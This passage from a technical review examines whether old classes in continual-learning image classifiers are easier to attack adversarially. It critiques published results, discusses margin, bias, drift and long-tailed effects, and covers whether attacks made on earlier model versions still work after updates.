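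The task-incremental table is harder to interpret. If the EWC entries are drops in accuracy, PGD cut accuracy from 98.5% to 14.7%, but if they are the accuracy left after the attack, PGD cut it only to 83.8%. As noted above, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack either succeeded completely or had no effect, depending on the reading. One entry for online EWC is 98.6, which is too large to be a drop because accuracy before the attack was 98.2%.

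A mismatch between the attack and the test could make an attack have no effect, even on an undefended network. Suppose the attack used all ten outputs, but the test used only the active pair, the one for the named task. The attack might change an image of a 0 just enough to make "6" the highest of the ten scores, and then stop. The test would compare only the scores for "0" and "1", so the network would still classify the image as "0".

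Targeted attacks would mostly fail in the same way. For an image of a 0, eight of the ten targets are outside the active pair and one is the correct answer, so only the target "1" could cause an error. If the attack always succeeded with that target and had no other effect, accuracy would be about 89%. The entries of 83.8 for PGD and 77.6 for Carlini-Wagner are not far below this. The 32.0 for FGSM is much lower, though a single large step could also damage images in ways unrelated to the target.

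This explanation requires only one mistake, the same wrong caption on all three tables, and it makes the 98.6 for online EWC ordinary variation between runs. The alternative is that one table's caption is right, the other two are wrong, and the correctly captioned table contains an impossible entry. The first explanation seems more likely, but only the raw results or the attack code could show which is correct. If the first is correct, most of the targeted attacks in the task-incremental setting failed.

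### Other problems with the attacks

If the entries in the table above are accuracy after the attack, the one-step attack lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 16 comparisons. This fails the first of Carlini and colleagues' checks, so either PGD was badly tuned or the two attacks had different budgets. The table headings and the captions of the class-incremental table and the charts don't give a budget, so they don't show which explanation is right.

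The targeted results in the domain-incremental setting are also hard to explain. With only two outputs, one for even digits and one for odd, raising the probability of one lowers the other by the same amount. A one-step attack targeting the wrong output should therefore change each pixel exactly as the untargeted attack does, and leave EWC with the same 0.0% accuracy. An attack targeting the correct output should not lower accuracy, and an even mix of the two should leave accuracy between about 39% and 50%. The actual entry, 19.1, fits none of these cases. The attacks may have had different budgets, or the network may have had more than two outputs.

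XdG shouldn't appear in the domain-incremental table. It needs to know the task to select which hidden units to switch off, so van de Ven and Tolias use it only in the task-incremental setting, where it reached 99.10%. Khan and colleagues must either have supplied the task, in which case the setting is mislabeled, or have run something other than the usual form of XdG.

Some of the accuracies before the attack also differ from those in the original comparison. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC scored 63.95% in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments and 78.6% in Khan and colleagues', while Online EWC scored 64.32% and 78.2%, respectively. The results for SI, LwF and the two forms of generative replay agree within about two points, so the difference is specific to EWC. This is another sign that the two studies' set-ups differed, though it doesn't make the attack results wrong.

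### Can an attacker reach any class?

According to the study's abstract, "any class belonging to any task can be easily targeted", and the attacker can choose a target from any other task. The same claim appears in the conclusion for both current and earlier tasks.

The iCaRL results support the first half of the claim well. Under each of the three untargeted attacks, an average of at most 3.7% of images kept their correct label. Since the five tasks are weighted equally, no task could have kept more than 18.5%. This per-task limit falls to 2.5% for the one-step attack and 0.5% for Carlini-Wagner, so the classifier mislabeled almost all old and new digits under these two attacks, the strongest of the three.

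There is less evidence that the attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives, because accuracy also falls when an image gets a wrong label other than the target. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks leave accuracy at 10.0%, which is what complete success would produce, but other patterns of error could give the same average. The one-step attack leaves accuracy at 8.8%, slightly below the level for complete success, so some images that already showed the target digit must have lost their correct label.

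In the other two settings, the claim can't be true as stated, because the network has only two possible answers for any image. Even if a test's target is labeled "7" in these settings, a successful attack means something different than it does for iCaRL.

Khan and colleagues also conclude that continual learning methods are more vulnerable to attack. That claim requires a comparison with a network that learned all the digits together, which the domain- and class-incremental tables don't include. Mi and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, but their jointly trained network lost all its accuracy under PGD, so the comparison couldn't show a continual learner doing worse.

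### Are the old classes worse off?

The claim that old classes are easier to attack rests on the task-by-task charts. The text gives no attack success rates for old and new classes, no estimate of the difference between them and no significance test. Several features of the experiment could also produce a difference in the charts even if a class's age has no effect.

The charts show accuracy, so a low score may reflect ordinary forgetting rather than vulnerability to attack. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC misclassified more than a fifth of the images before any attack, probably more often on older tasks. iCaRL provides better evidence because its accuracy before the attack was 90.4%, but its errors may still have been spread unevenly across tasks.

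The class order never changed, so any difference between the first and last tasks could come from the shapes of the digits rather than from when they were learned. New random seeds don't rule this out, because each run compares the same old digits with the same new ones.

Each panel of the targeted charts has one target label, and the choice of label affects which task looks the most robust. Suppose the target is 0 and the attack works on every image. Images of 0 still count as correct, so accuracy is about 50% on the first task and zero on the other four. This makes the oldest task look the most robust, while a target of 9 would make the newest task look the most robust. These differences cancel only in an average over all ten targets.

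For iCaRL, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack left so little accuracy that two tasks could differ by at most half a point. Targeted PGD left 27.8%, which is enough for a real difference to show, but with a spread of 8.72 points. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, and each task varies by about as much, a difference of less than roughly eight points between two tasks could easily be chance in charts that average ten runs. Single tasks probably vary more than the average does, which would raise the threshold.

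The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect of class age. The same data could test this better if Khan and colleagues reported a success rate for each pair of digits, but a convincing answer would still require training on the classes in other orders.

### What later authors cite the study for

Later researchers mostly cite the study by Khan and colleagues for its finding that continual learning models are generally vulnerable to adversarial attack. Kim and Lee credit the study with showing this first, and Mi and colleagues cite the same finding. Neither paper cites it for a difference between old and new classes.

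Kim and Lee also cite the study, along with another, for the finding that robustness tends to decrease as a model learns more tasks and classes. This finding is about the whole model over time, so it doesn't show that old classes are easier to attack than new ones. A model can become easier to attack after every task even if its old and new classes are always equally easy to attack.

### Undefended models on photographs

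Mi and colleagues provide the most detailed results for undefended learners on photographs. In their five-task CIFAR-10 experiment, they used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack plain experience replay and three methods that build on it. DER also stores the network's old outputs for each saved image, DER++ adds the true labels, and X-DER updates the memory and prepares the network for classes it has not yet learned.

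In the supplement to their paper, Mi and colleagues define the final score as a plain average over the tasks, so five times that average is the most accuracy any one task could have kept under attack. The last column of the table below shows this maximum for the class-incremental setting. The other figures are their averages over three runs, all in percent.

| Method | Images in memory | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under PGD | Most that one task could have kept |
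|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 0 | 19.66 | 5.17 | 25.9 |
| Experience replay | 200 | 48.80 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Experience replay | 5,120 | 83.34 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| DER | 200 | 62.71 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| DER | 5,120 | 83.99 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| DER++ | 200 | 65.55 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 85.74 | 1.51 | 7.6 |
| X-DER | 200 | 60.96 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| X-DER | 5,120 | 69.93 | 0.21 | 1.1 |

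For seven of the eight replay results, old and new tasks could differ by at most 1.4 points under attack. Mi and colleagues didn't report results for these models at a smaller attack budget, which might have revealed a larger difference.

The network without protection had an accuracy of 19.66% before the attack, which suggests that it remembered only the newest task. The 5.17% left under attack must therefore come almost entirely from that task, where accuracy fell to about 26%. The newest classes look far more robust than the old ones only because the network had no correct answers on the old classes for the attack to overturn.

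Mi and colleagues also suggest that images of *new* classes are prone to attack, because early in the training of a new task an attack readily makes the network classify them as past classes. Their argument concerns attacks during adversarial training, and they derive its consequences from the training loss instead of counting successful attacks. It describes old classes as easy for an attacker to make the network predict, which doesn't mean that images of old classes are easier to attack.

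Kim and Lee came closer to the measurement needed here because they counted only images that the final model classified correctly before the attack. They used AutoAttack at 8/255 on final models trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. The attack succeeded on 92.8% of the correctly classified images for iCaRL, 86.2% for ER-ACE and 83.5% for ER-AML. ER-ACE and ER-AML are forms of experience replay that use different training losses for new and stored images.

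These rates are compatible with a much larger effect of class age than Mi and colleagues' results are. For ER-AML, 16.5% of the correctly classified images kept their label under attack. If a tenth of the correctly classified images came from each task, the attack could have failed on every image from one task and still produced that average. Kim and Lee didn't break down the direct attacks by class or task, so the images that kept their label could be mostly from old classes, mostly from new ones or an even mix. Their attacks were also untargeted.

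One of their methods, GDumb, could be a useful control in such a breakdown. It trains a fresh network on a balanced memory of all the classes, so it doesn't learn any class more recently than another. If the classes at the end of the sequence were also harder to attack in GDumb, the cause would have to be something other than recent training.

Kim and Lee's results on handwritten digits agree with Khan and colleagues' for iCaRL, but they vary widely between methods. At a budget of 0.3, all three of their attacks succeeded on 95.3% of correctly classified images for iCaRL. For GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML, the rates were between 12.7% and 18.8%. Attacks at that budget usually succeed against undefended networks, so these low rates may partly reflect how the attacks were set up. Even so, results for iCaRL alone are a poor guide to how other class-incremental methods respond.

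*SHIELD* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of a class's age from the effect of what it depicts. It tests an undefended continual learner based on a hypernetwork, a second network that generates the classifier's weights for each task. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, even small perturbations sharply reduced accuracy. The tests include ten strengths of the one-step attack. Some results compare accuracy just after the model learned each task with accuracy on all tasks after the last one, which compares the same classes when they are new and when they are old. But the scores are averages over tasks, and a fall in accuracy under attack can still include ordinary forgetting.

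Liu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on photographs, but always with an old class as the target. Their attacker has only the first model, which has no output for later classes, so the experiments can't compare old targets with new ones. The attack also has to keep working after every later update, so its success depends on how much the model changes as well as on how vulnerable the target class is.

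## Why might old and new classes differ?

An update can make an old class easier to attack by lowering its margins or by making its scores more sensitive to small changes in the image. Researchers have measured several side effects of continual training that should do one or the other. No published experiment appears to test whether these side effects change attack success on old and new classes, so that link is still an inference. A gap between old and new classes could also come from what the classes depict, or simply be ordinary forgetting.

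### Margin and slope

Suppose an attacker wants the model to label an image of class i as class t. The attack must close the margin zᵢ(x) − zₜ(x), where z is the model's score for a class. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the worst direction, the margin falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. This sum is the L1 norm of the gradient; call it the slope. The smallest per-pixel change that works is therefore roughly the margin divided by the slope:

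d(i → t) ≈ (zᵢ(x) − zₜ(x)) / ‖∇zᵢ(x) − ∇zₜ(x)‖₁

This kind of estimate comes from *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that treats the network as linear near the image and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. It repeats this step because a real network isn't linear. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the version for a limit on the change's overall length, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the version for a per-pixel limit.

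The invented numbers below show how an update could expose an old class at the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Image | Margin | Slope | Smallest change | Attack at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old class, before the update | 4 | 100 | 0.040 | fails |
| Old class, after the update | 1.5 | 150 | 0.010 | succeeds |
| New class, after the update | 6 | 150 | 0.040 | fails |

Either change alone would have been enough for the attack on the old class to succeed. The distance is 0.015 with the lower margin and the original slope, and 0.027 with the original margin and the higher slope. The new class has the same slope as the old one but resists the attack because its margin is four times as large.

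A large margin doesn't prove robustness, because the margin also depends on the scale of the scores. If an update multiplied every score by ten, the margin and the slope would both grow tenfold, and the distance to the decision boundary would stay the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed this effect in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* when they rescaled the last layer of a trained network. Accuracy under AutoAttack didn't change, but PGD became weaker, which made the network look more robust. Comparing a class's robustness before and after an update therefore requires both the margin and the slope.

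The estimate covers only the boundary between two classes. A targeted attack must raise the target class's score above every other class's score, so the true distance can be larger than the estimate. It can also be larger or smaller because the network is nonlinear.

### Scores that favour new classes

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes a score for each class from the image's features, a list of numbers produced by the earlier layers. It multiplies each feature by a weight for that class, sums the results, and adds a constant. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* that after an update, both the weights and the constants were much larger for new classes than for old ones. They attributed this to the training data, which contain many images of new classes and few or none of old ones.

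Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, tested how much of the lost accuracy is due to the last layer. They trained a network with a replay memory on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes. Then they froze all the layers except the last and retrained the last layer on all the images, old and new. Accuracy on the 100 classes improved by 20% but was still lower than that of a network trained on everything at once. They attributed the remaining gap to the features.

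*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the same split and counted the errors. The final network, trained with a replay memory and distillation, misclassified 5,326 of the 8,000 old test images and labeled 4,314 of those as one of the 20 new classes. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 99 wrong labels, about 1,080 would have gone to new classes. The network misclassified 383 of the 2,000 new images. Zhao and colleagues then shrank the new classes' weights until their average size matched that of the old classes' weights. This raised accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2% without further training. A network trained on all the data reached 70.1%.

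Distillation didn't reduce this bias. Without it, the network classified 4,027 old images as new classes, slightly fewer than with it. Zhao and colleagues explain that their distillation loss compares the old and new networks' responses among old classes only. It penalises the network heavily for confusing an airplane with an automobile, another old class, but hardly at all for confusing an airplane with a ship, a new class. A penalty in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) has the same limitation. It keeps the margins between pairs of old classes constant, so it is zero if every old score falls by the same amount, even though such a fall cuts the airplane's margin over every new class.

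If training raises the scores of all new classes, attacks from old to new classes should get easier, attacks from new to old should get harder, and attacks within either group should stay about as hard as before. Suppose an image of an airplane, an old class, has a margin of 3 over "ship", a new class, and a ship image has a margin of 3 over "airplane". If both slopes are 150, the distance formula gives a required change of 0.020 for each. Adding 2 to every new-class score lowers the airplane's margin to 1 and its distance to 0.007. It raises the ship's margin to 5 and its distance to 0.033, just beyond a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Margins between two old classes, or between two new ones, don't change.

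Researchers have measured the bias many times, but its effect on attacks is inferred. It could be tested with little compute by attacking the final model, applying Zhao and colleagues' rescaling, and attacking it again. If the gap between the two attack directions mostly disappeared, the bias would have caused most of it.

The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls the phenomenon task-recency bias. *SPARS* (2026) reports that the bias more often favours new classes but can also favour old ones, and that corrections to the output do not remove its underlying causes.

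In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated the forgetting that such a correction can fix from the forgetting it can't. They studied replay methods like DER, which train the network to reproduce its stored scores. Some of these scores belong to classes that the network learned only after it saved the image. When Deng and colleagues stopped matching those scores, accuracy fell a lot, but adding one constant per task to the outputs recovered most of the loss. When they instead reassigned the stored scores among the wrong classes that the network already knew when it saved the image, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and by 4.0 points even after the correction. The correction can't repair this smaller loss because it doesn't change the margins between classes of the same task.

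*DLER* (2026) disagrees with the 2019 papers about where the bias is. It studies online continual learning, in which the model sees a stream of data and can't return to it freely, and trains on CIFAR-100 in two stages of 50 classes. A class's score depends on the size of the weights and features and on the angle between them. Using only the angle at test time lowered accuracy, especially on the old classes, so size was helping the old classes in this setting and the bias was mainly in the angle. Hou and colleagues had removed size to help the old classes, but they did so during training as well. If the bias is in the angle, shrinking the new classes' weights may not remove it, so a failed rescaling test wouldn't rule out bias as a cause.

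### Few old examples

Zhao and colleagues' replay memory held 2,000 images. During the last of their five tasks, that left 25 images for each of the 80 old classes, compared with 500 for each new class. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that so few images represent only a narrow part of their class. The network's decision boundary can then lie close to the stored images, which leaves other images of the same class near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

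Nobody has measured how this affects attacks on old and new classes, but attacks on networks trained on long-tailed datasets are a close comparison. In a long-tailed dataset, some classes have many images and others have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Researchers have reported the results of these attacks separately for common and rare classes.

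Wu, Liu and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. PGD at 8/255 again reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so only adversarially trained networks could show differences between classes. In those networks, robust accuracy was lower for rarer classes. The researchers also trained a network on a balanced dataset with the same total number of images. The common classes were less robust in this network than in the one trained on imbalanced data, so the imbalance had made some classes more robust and others less robust.

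A simple model explains why. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, considered two classes described by n features. Each feature is η on average for the common class and −η for the rare one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The common class has r times as many examples. For the classifier that makes the fewest ordinary errors, the share of rare-class examples that are wrong under an attack of size ε is

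Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n·η) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error grows with r because the best way to reduce total errors is to move the boundary toward the rare class. With n = 4, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the error is 16% for two equally common classes. At r = 50 it is 49% for the rare class, and the same calculation gives 2% for the common one.

Cho and colleagues' experiments on long-tailed CIFAR-10 show a similar split. After standard adversarial training, accuracy over all classes was 52.71% on unaltered images and 29.30% under PGD, while accuracy on the tail classes was 12.7% and 1.0%. Most of the tail errors under PGD were therefore ordinary errors that the model also makes without an attack. But assuming the attack corrected no mistakes, it overturned 92% of the correct predictions on the tail, compared with 44% overall, so the tail's correct predictions were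 also much easier to overturn.

How rare a class is in the training data can affect its robustness more than what the class depicts. In *TAET* (2025), a network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 did poorly on cat, horse, ship and truck. Cat is also weak in balanced training, but the other three are normally among the more robust classes, and they are among the rarest in the long-tailed set.

The long-tailed results also help to separate bias from overfitting. One remedy for bias is to subtract from each class's score a constant that depends on the class's size. When Wu, Liu and colleagues did this after adversarial training, accuracy rose from 62.33% to 74.25% on unaltered images, but only from 28.15% to 30.45% under AutoAttack. If continual learners behave the same way, correcting their bias will lead them to classify many forgotten images correctly again, but won't make most of those images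 hard to attack.

Building the correction into training helps the rare classes more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) relies on a loss of this type. In Cho and colleagues' long-tailed experiments, Yue and colleagues' method raised PGD accuracy on the tail from 1.0% to 22.0% in the best version of the network saved during training. The network then overfitted. By the end of training, tail accuracy had dropped to 8.7%, while accuracy over all classes had dropped from 35.87% to 29.40%, about half as many points. Yue and colleagues found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, eases this kind of overfitting and makes the network more robust. Rare classes are still a separate research target, and *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026)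 reports tail robustness on its own because averages can hide failures there.

Long-tailed training is an imperfect comparison for continual learning in two ways. A long-tailed network has never seen more than a few images of its rare classes, whereas a continual learner once trained on all the airplane images and may keep useful features. Replay can also repeat stored images many times, which gives an old class more weight in training than its number of images alone would give it. This reduces the bias toward new classes but increases the risk of overfitting.

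Overfitting to the stored images should produce a different pattern from bias. Unseen airplane images should be easier to turn into any other class, old or new, while the stored airplane images should resist attack. An experimenter could check this by comparing attacks on stored images with attacks on unseen test images of the same class. Ship → airplane attacks should get harder, because the network labels an image "airplane" only if it resembles one of the few stored ones.

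### Feature drift

When a network trains on ships and trucks, its features for airplanes change too. The last layer's weights may still fit the old features, which shrinks the airplanes' margins even if nothing raises the new classes' scores. Hou and colleagues list this mismatch and the larger weights of new classes as separate effects of imbalance. They also found that the weight vectors of new classes often lie close to those of old ones, which makes the classes easier to confuse.

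Measuring drift normally requires old images. Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, found a way to estimate it without them, using a targeted attack. Like iCaRL, their classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest average features, called the prototype. After each task, the method updates the prototype of every old class as follows:

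1. Select the 100 new images whose features in the old network are closest to the old prototype.
2. Alter these images in three steps so that their features move toward the prototype.
3. Keep the altered images that the old network now assigns to the old class.
4. Pass them through both the old and the updated network, and average the change in their features.
5. Add this average change to the old prototype.

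To check the estimates, the researchers used old images to calculate the true drift on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks. They compared the directions of the estimated and true drift by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was about 0.9 at first and fell to 0.7 as the network drifted further. An earlier method, SDC, which tracks unaltered new images, reached about 0.15. Better estimates also improved final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, which was 46.48%, compared with 41.31% for prototypes left unchanged.

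This is direct evidence that an attacker can give new images the features of an old class, and that the altered images move roughly as the real old images do when the network changes. It doesn't establish that new → old attacks succeed at 8/255, because Goswami and colleagues set no perturbation budget. They only clipped pixels to valid values, and they report that their changes were much larger than those of conventional attacks.

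*AAKR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Yu and colleagues altered new images until the old network recognised old classes in them, then trained the updated network on the altered images with the old network's labels. In one test, the network first learned 15 classes and then five more, one at a time. The overlap score between predicted and true regions for the first 15 classes rose from 63.41 to 74.33. But the training also teaches the network that a new image with the right perturbation belongs to an old class. That might make old classes easier to target, which Yu and colleagues didn't test.

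If the last layer doesn't adapt, drift should make airplane images easier to turn into both old and new classes. It could make ship images either easier or harder to turn into airplanes, because the features that the last layer treats as typical of airplanes may end up closer to the ships or further from them, depending on how the network changed. Researchers have measured the drift and the resulting loss of accuracy, but not its effect on the margins of attacked images.

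### A steeper loss surface

The mechanisms so far mostly lower the margin. Kim and Lee propose that continual learning also raises the slope. On Split MNIST, they took two measurements after each task. The first is the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which they call a local Lipschitz constant:

Lₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖∇J(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

Here J is the loss of the model after task t. The second quantity is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. It measures how sharply the loss curves when those weights change. Both quantities grew from task to task. Kim and Lee interpret this to mean that the network has to draw finer and steeper boundaries as the number of classes rises.

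The researchers looked for a difference between old and new classes because similarity between model versions couldn't explain all of their results. Attacks made on the four-task model worked better on the five-task model than the reverse, although similarity is the same in both directions. The success rates were 94.1% and 84.3% for iCaRL, and 10.9% and 4.7% for GDumb. GDumb learns all its classes together, so the asymmetry in its results can't come from class age. Having more classes, or fewer stored images for each, would be enough to cause it.

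There is also a problem with reading the first measurement as a slope. It uses the gradient of the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as on how fast the scores change. With two classes, the relation is

‖∇J‖ = (1 − p) · ‖∇(margin)‖

where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. At a margin of 4, 1 − p is 0.018, and at a margin of 1.5 it is 0.182. So if the margin fell from 4 to 1.5 and the slope stayed the same, the gradient of the loss would still grow about tenfold. Kim and Lee's average could therefore rise because the slope rises, because margins shrink, or because the model has forgotten some of the images.

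The Hessian has a similar weakness, since it is also close to zero when the network is very confident. It also describes changes to the network's weights, whereas an attacker changes the image. Measuring the gradient of the margin would settle the question.

Even a real increase in slope wouldn't by itself make old classes differ from new ones. Kim and Lee averaged over images without splitting them by the age of their class. If the slope rises equally for all classes, attacks get easier in every direction. Old classes become less robust than new ones only if their images lie in steeper regions or their margins don't grow with the slope. The invented example at the start of this discussion illustrates the difference in margins, since both classes end with a slope of 150 but only the new one has a margin to match.

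### Classes that are weak at any age

Some classes are easy to attack even in a network that learned all of them together. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured the robust accuracy of each class under PGD in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. The table below groups their CIFAR-10 results by the five tasks of the running example, for a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. This network learned all the classes at the same time, so none of the differences can come from some classes being older than others.

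| Task in the example | Robust accuracy of each class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane 63.8, automobile 71.6 | 67.7 |
| 2 | bird 39.1, cat 25.3 | 32.2 |
| 3 | deer 36.7, dog 38.6 | 37.7 |
| 4 | frog 57.4, horse 59.5 | 58.5 |
| 5 | ship 63.1, truck 66.8 | 65.0 |

The eight classes that would be old average 49.0%, and the two that would be new average 65.0%. This 16-point gap comes entirely from the classes themselves, but an experimenter who found it in a continual learner might blame forgetting or bias. Reversing the task order wouldn't remove the gap. The old classes would then average 48.3% and the new ones, airplane and automobile, 67.7%, because the weak animal classes come in the middle of the order either way.

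Tian and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by robustness was fairly stable across four defences and several attacks. Even on handwritten digits, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the classes differed by up to six points. Khan and colleagues never varied the class order in their digit experiments, so these differences could have affected their results.

Most of these measurements come from networks with adversarial training, which widens the differences between classes. But Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found differences in ordinary networks. They compared the accuracy profiles of different architectures, meaning how far the accuracy on each class is above or below the network's average. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between any two profiles was above 0.93. Changes to the training procedure, such as a different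 optimiser, had little effect. They concluded that the cause lies in the data, and suggested that cats and dogs do badly because they share many features.

Later work shows the same pattern. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 24.2% and 30.9% for the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes in one network before its method improved them. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) classifies frog and the four weakest animals in the table above as hard classes. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews many training methods meant to narrow the gaps between classes and offers a way to measure the gap in a trained model without running attacks.

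Continual training can preserve these differences between classes and create new ones. The long-tailed results show that having few examples can make ships and trucks vulnerable, even though they are robust in balanced training. So a class's robustness in joint training is a baseline to subtract, as with the class pairs discussed earlier. It can't rule out an effect of the class's age.

### Ordinary forgetting

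Zhao and colleagues' final network correctly classified 33% of images from old classes and 81% from new classes before any attack, so its robust accuracy would almost certainly be lower for old classes. Counting only the images it classified correctly before the attack removes this part of the gap, as in the earlier worked example.

Counting only correctly classified images doesn't fully remove the effect of forgetting, because forgetting and vulnerability to attack both follow from a loss of margin. Suppose the margins of airplane images over "ship" are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with a slope of 100 for every image. An attack at 8/255 can close a margin of about 3.1, so it succeeds on 39% of the images. If an update then lowers every margin by 2, a quarter of the images fall below zero, and the model misclassifies them without an attack. The rest have margins between 0 and 6, and the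 attack succeeds on 52% of them. The same shift therefore causes both the forgetting and a 13-point rise in the attack's success rate among correctly classified images.

The size of this effect depends on how the margins are distributed. If most airplanes with small margins are now misclassified, and those still classified correctly had very large margins to begin with, the attack success rate could stay the same or even fall. A class can therefore be severely forgotten while the images still classified correctly are no easier to attack.

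An experimenter can separate the two components of the distance by matching images on their margins. Each airplane with a given margin over "ship" is paired with a ship that has the same margin over "airplane" in the same model, and the experimenter compares the smallest changes that make the model classify each image as the other class. If the airplanes still need smaller changes, they have steeper slopes or more strongly curved boundaries, and lost margin doesn't fully explain their vulnerability. If the difference disappears, the old class is easier to attack because it has less margin. Bias, overfitting and drift could each have caused that loss, and telling them apart would require the rescaling test, the comparison of stored and unseen images, and a measurement of how far the features moved.

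## Does an attack made before an update still work after it?

An attacker who copied a classifier before it learned its newest classes can often still use that copy to make the updated model misclassify images. Making it output one particular old class is much harder, with success rates ranging from a few percent to nearly 100%, depending on the class and on how the model learns. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Kim and Lee tested untargeted attacks against the final version of each model, and Liu and colleagues tested targeted attacks whose target was always one of the ten oldest classes.

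### Old versions as substitutes

An earlier version of a model should be a good substitute for the current one, because the two usually share an architecture and the current weights started from the earlier ones. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested this within a single training run. The researchers saved the network after each pass through the training data and measured how well attacks transferred between the saved copies and the target network. The altered images remained partly effective, so the researchers reused them to do adversarial training with less computation. Unlike a continual learner, however, that network gained no new classes during training.

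Transfer between separately trained networks is a rough comparison for transfer across an update. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered ImageNet photographs using a common iterated attack with a budget of 16/255. The attack fooled the network it was made on 99.9% of the time and seven other ordinarily trained networks between 14.5% and 57.9% of the time.

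### Untargeted attacks from earlier versions

Kim and Lee trained four methods (iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML) on Split MNIST, with five tasks, and on Split CIFAR-100, with ten. They used the model from each task to alter test images, then tested the final model on those images. Their success rate counts only images that the final model classifies correctly without an attack.

For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, PGD images made with the first model fooled the final model, nine updates later, 70.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% for images made with the final model itself. For ER-ACE under AutoAttack, the rates were 44.3% and 86.2%. The older attack therefore kept about four-fifths of the direct attack's success rate for iCaRL and about half for ER-ACE. The perturbation budget was 8/255, half of Wang and colleagues', yet the 70.2% for iCaRL is above their whole range for separate networks, and the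 44.3% for ER-ACE is within it.

These differences don't isolate the effect of the updates, because Kim and Lee scored each attack only on the classes its model knew, which were ten for the first model and all 100 for the final one. The age of the attacker's copy and the age of the attacked classes therefore change together. If a direct attack on iCaRL's final model succeeded on 95% of the first-task images, the updates would have lowered the old attack's success rate by 25 points. If the direct attack succeeded on only 75%, that drop would be 5 points, and most of the reported gap would come from the oldest classes being harder to attack. Scoring the direct attack on the first-task classes alone would show which case is closer to the truth and provide half of the comparison between old and new classes that the field lacks.

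Some of the old attack's success may also come from the larger number of labels. The first model has nine wrong labels for each image, and the final model has 99. Even if the final model no longer assigns an altered image to the wrong class the attack pushed it toward, it can still classify the image as one of the 90 classes added later, which counts as a success in an untargeted success rate.

### Similarity and direction

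Kim and Lee attribute the transfer partly to the similarity between versions of a model. The more alike two versions are, the better an attack on one should work on the other. They cite *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which examined this link across different networks. There, transferred untargeted PGD images succeeded 75% of the time on AlexNet, an early design, and 92% on one of the much newer RegNet networks. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool with transferred images for 8 of the 14 attacks.

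If old attacks still work because the updated network is similar to the earlier one, then preventing forgetting conflicts with resisting those attacks. Many continual learning methods prevent forgetting by keeping the updated network close to its earlier version, which would also keep an attacker's copy of that version useful.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. With iCaRL on Split MNIST, attacks made on the four-task model succeeded on the five-task model 94.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% in the reverse direction. Kim and Lee attribute this difference to a loss of robustness with each task, and it favors an attacker who has an old copy of the model. Attacks made directly on the five-task model succeeded 95.3% of the time, so a single update barely weakened the older attack, although the 94.1% and 95.3% rates cover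 different sets of digits.

### Targeted attacks on the oldest classes

Liu and colleagues tested whether an attack can keep producing one chosen label while the model goes on learning. They split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into ten tasks of ten classes, and used each first-task class in turn as the target. Their attacker has the first model and the names of all 100 classes, including those the model will learn later, but none of the training images. The attacker adds the same change, called a universal perturbation, to every image. It can shift each pixel value by at most 32/255, or about an eighth of the full range.

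Liu and colleagues' attack, SAE (for "sustainable adversarial example"), uses guidance from both the first model and a public model that matches images with text. The public model provides a more general representation of the target class, which should depend less on the first classifier's peculiarities. They compared SAE with six existing attacks across nine continual learning methods.

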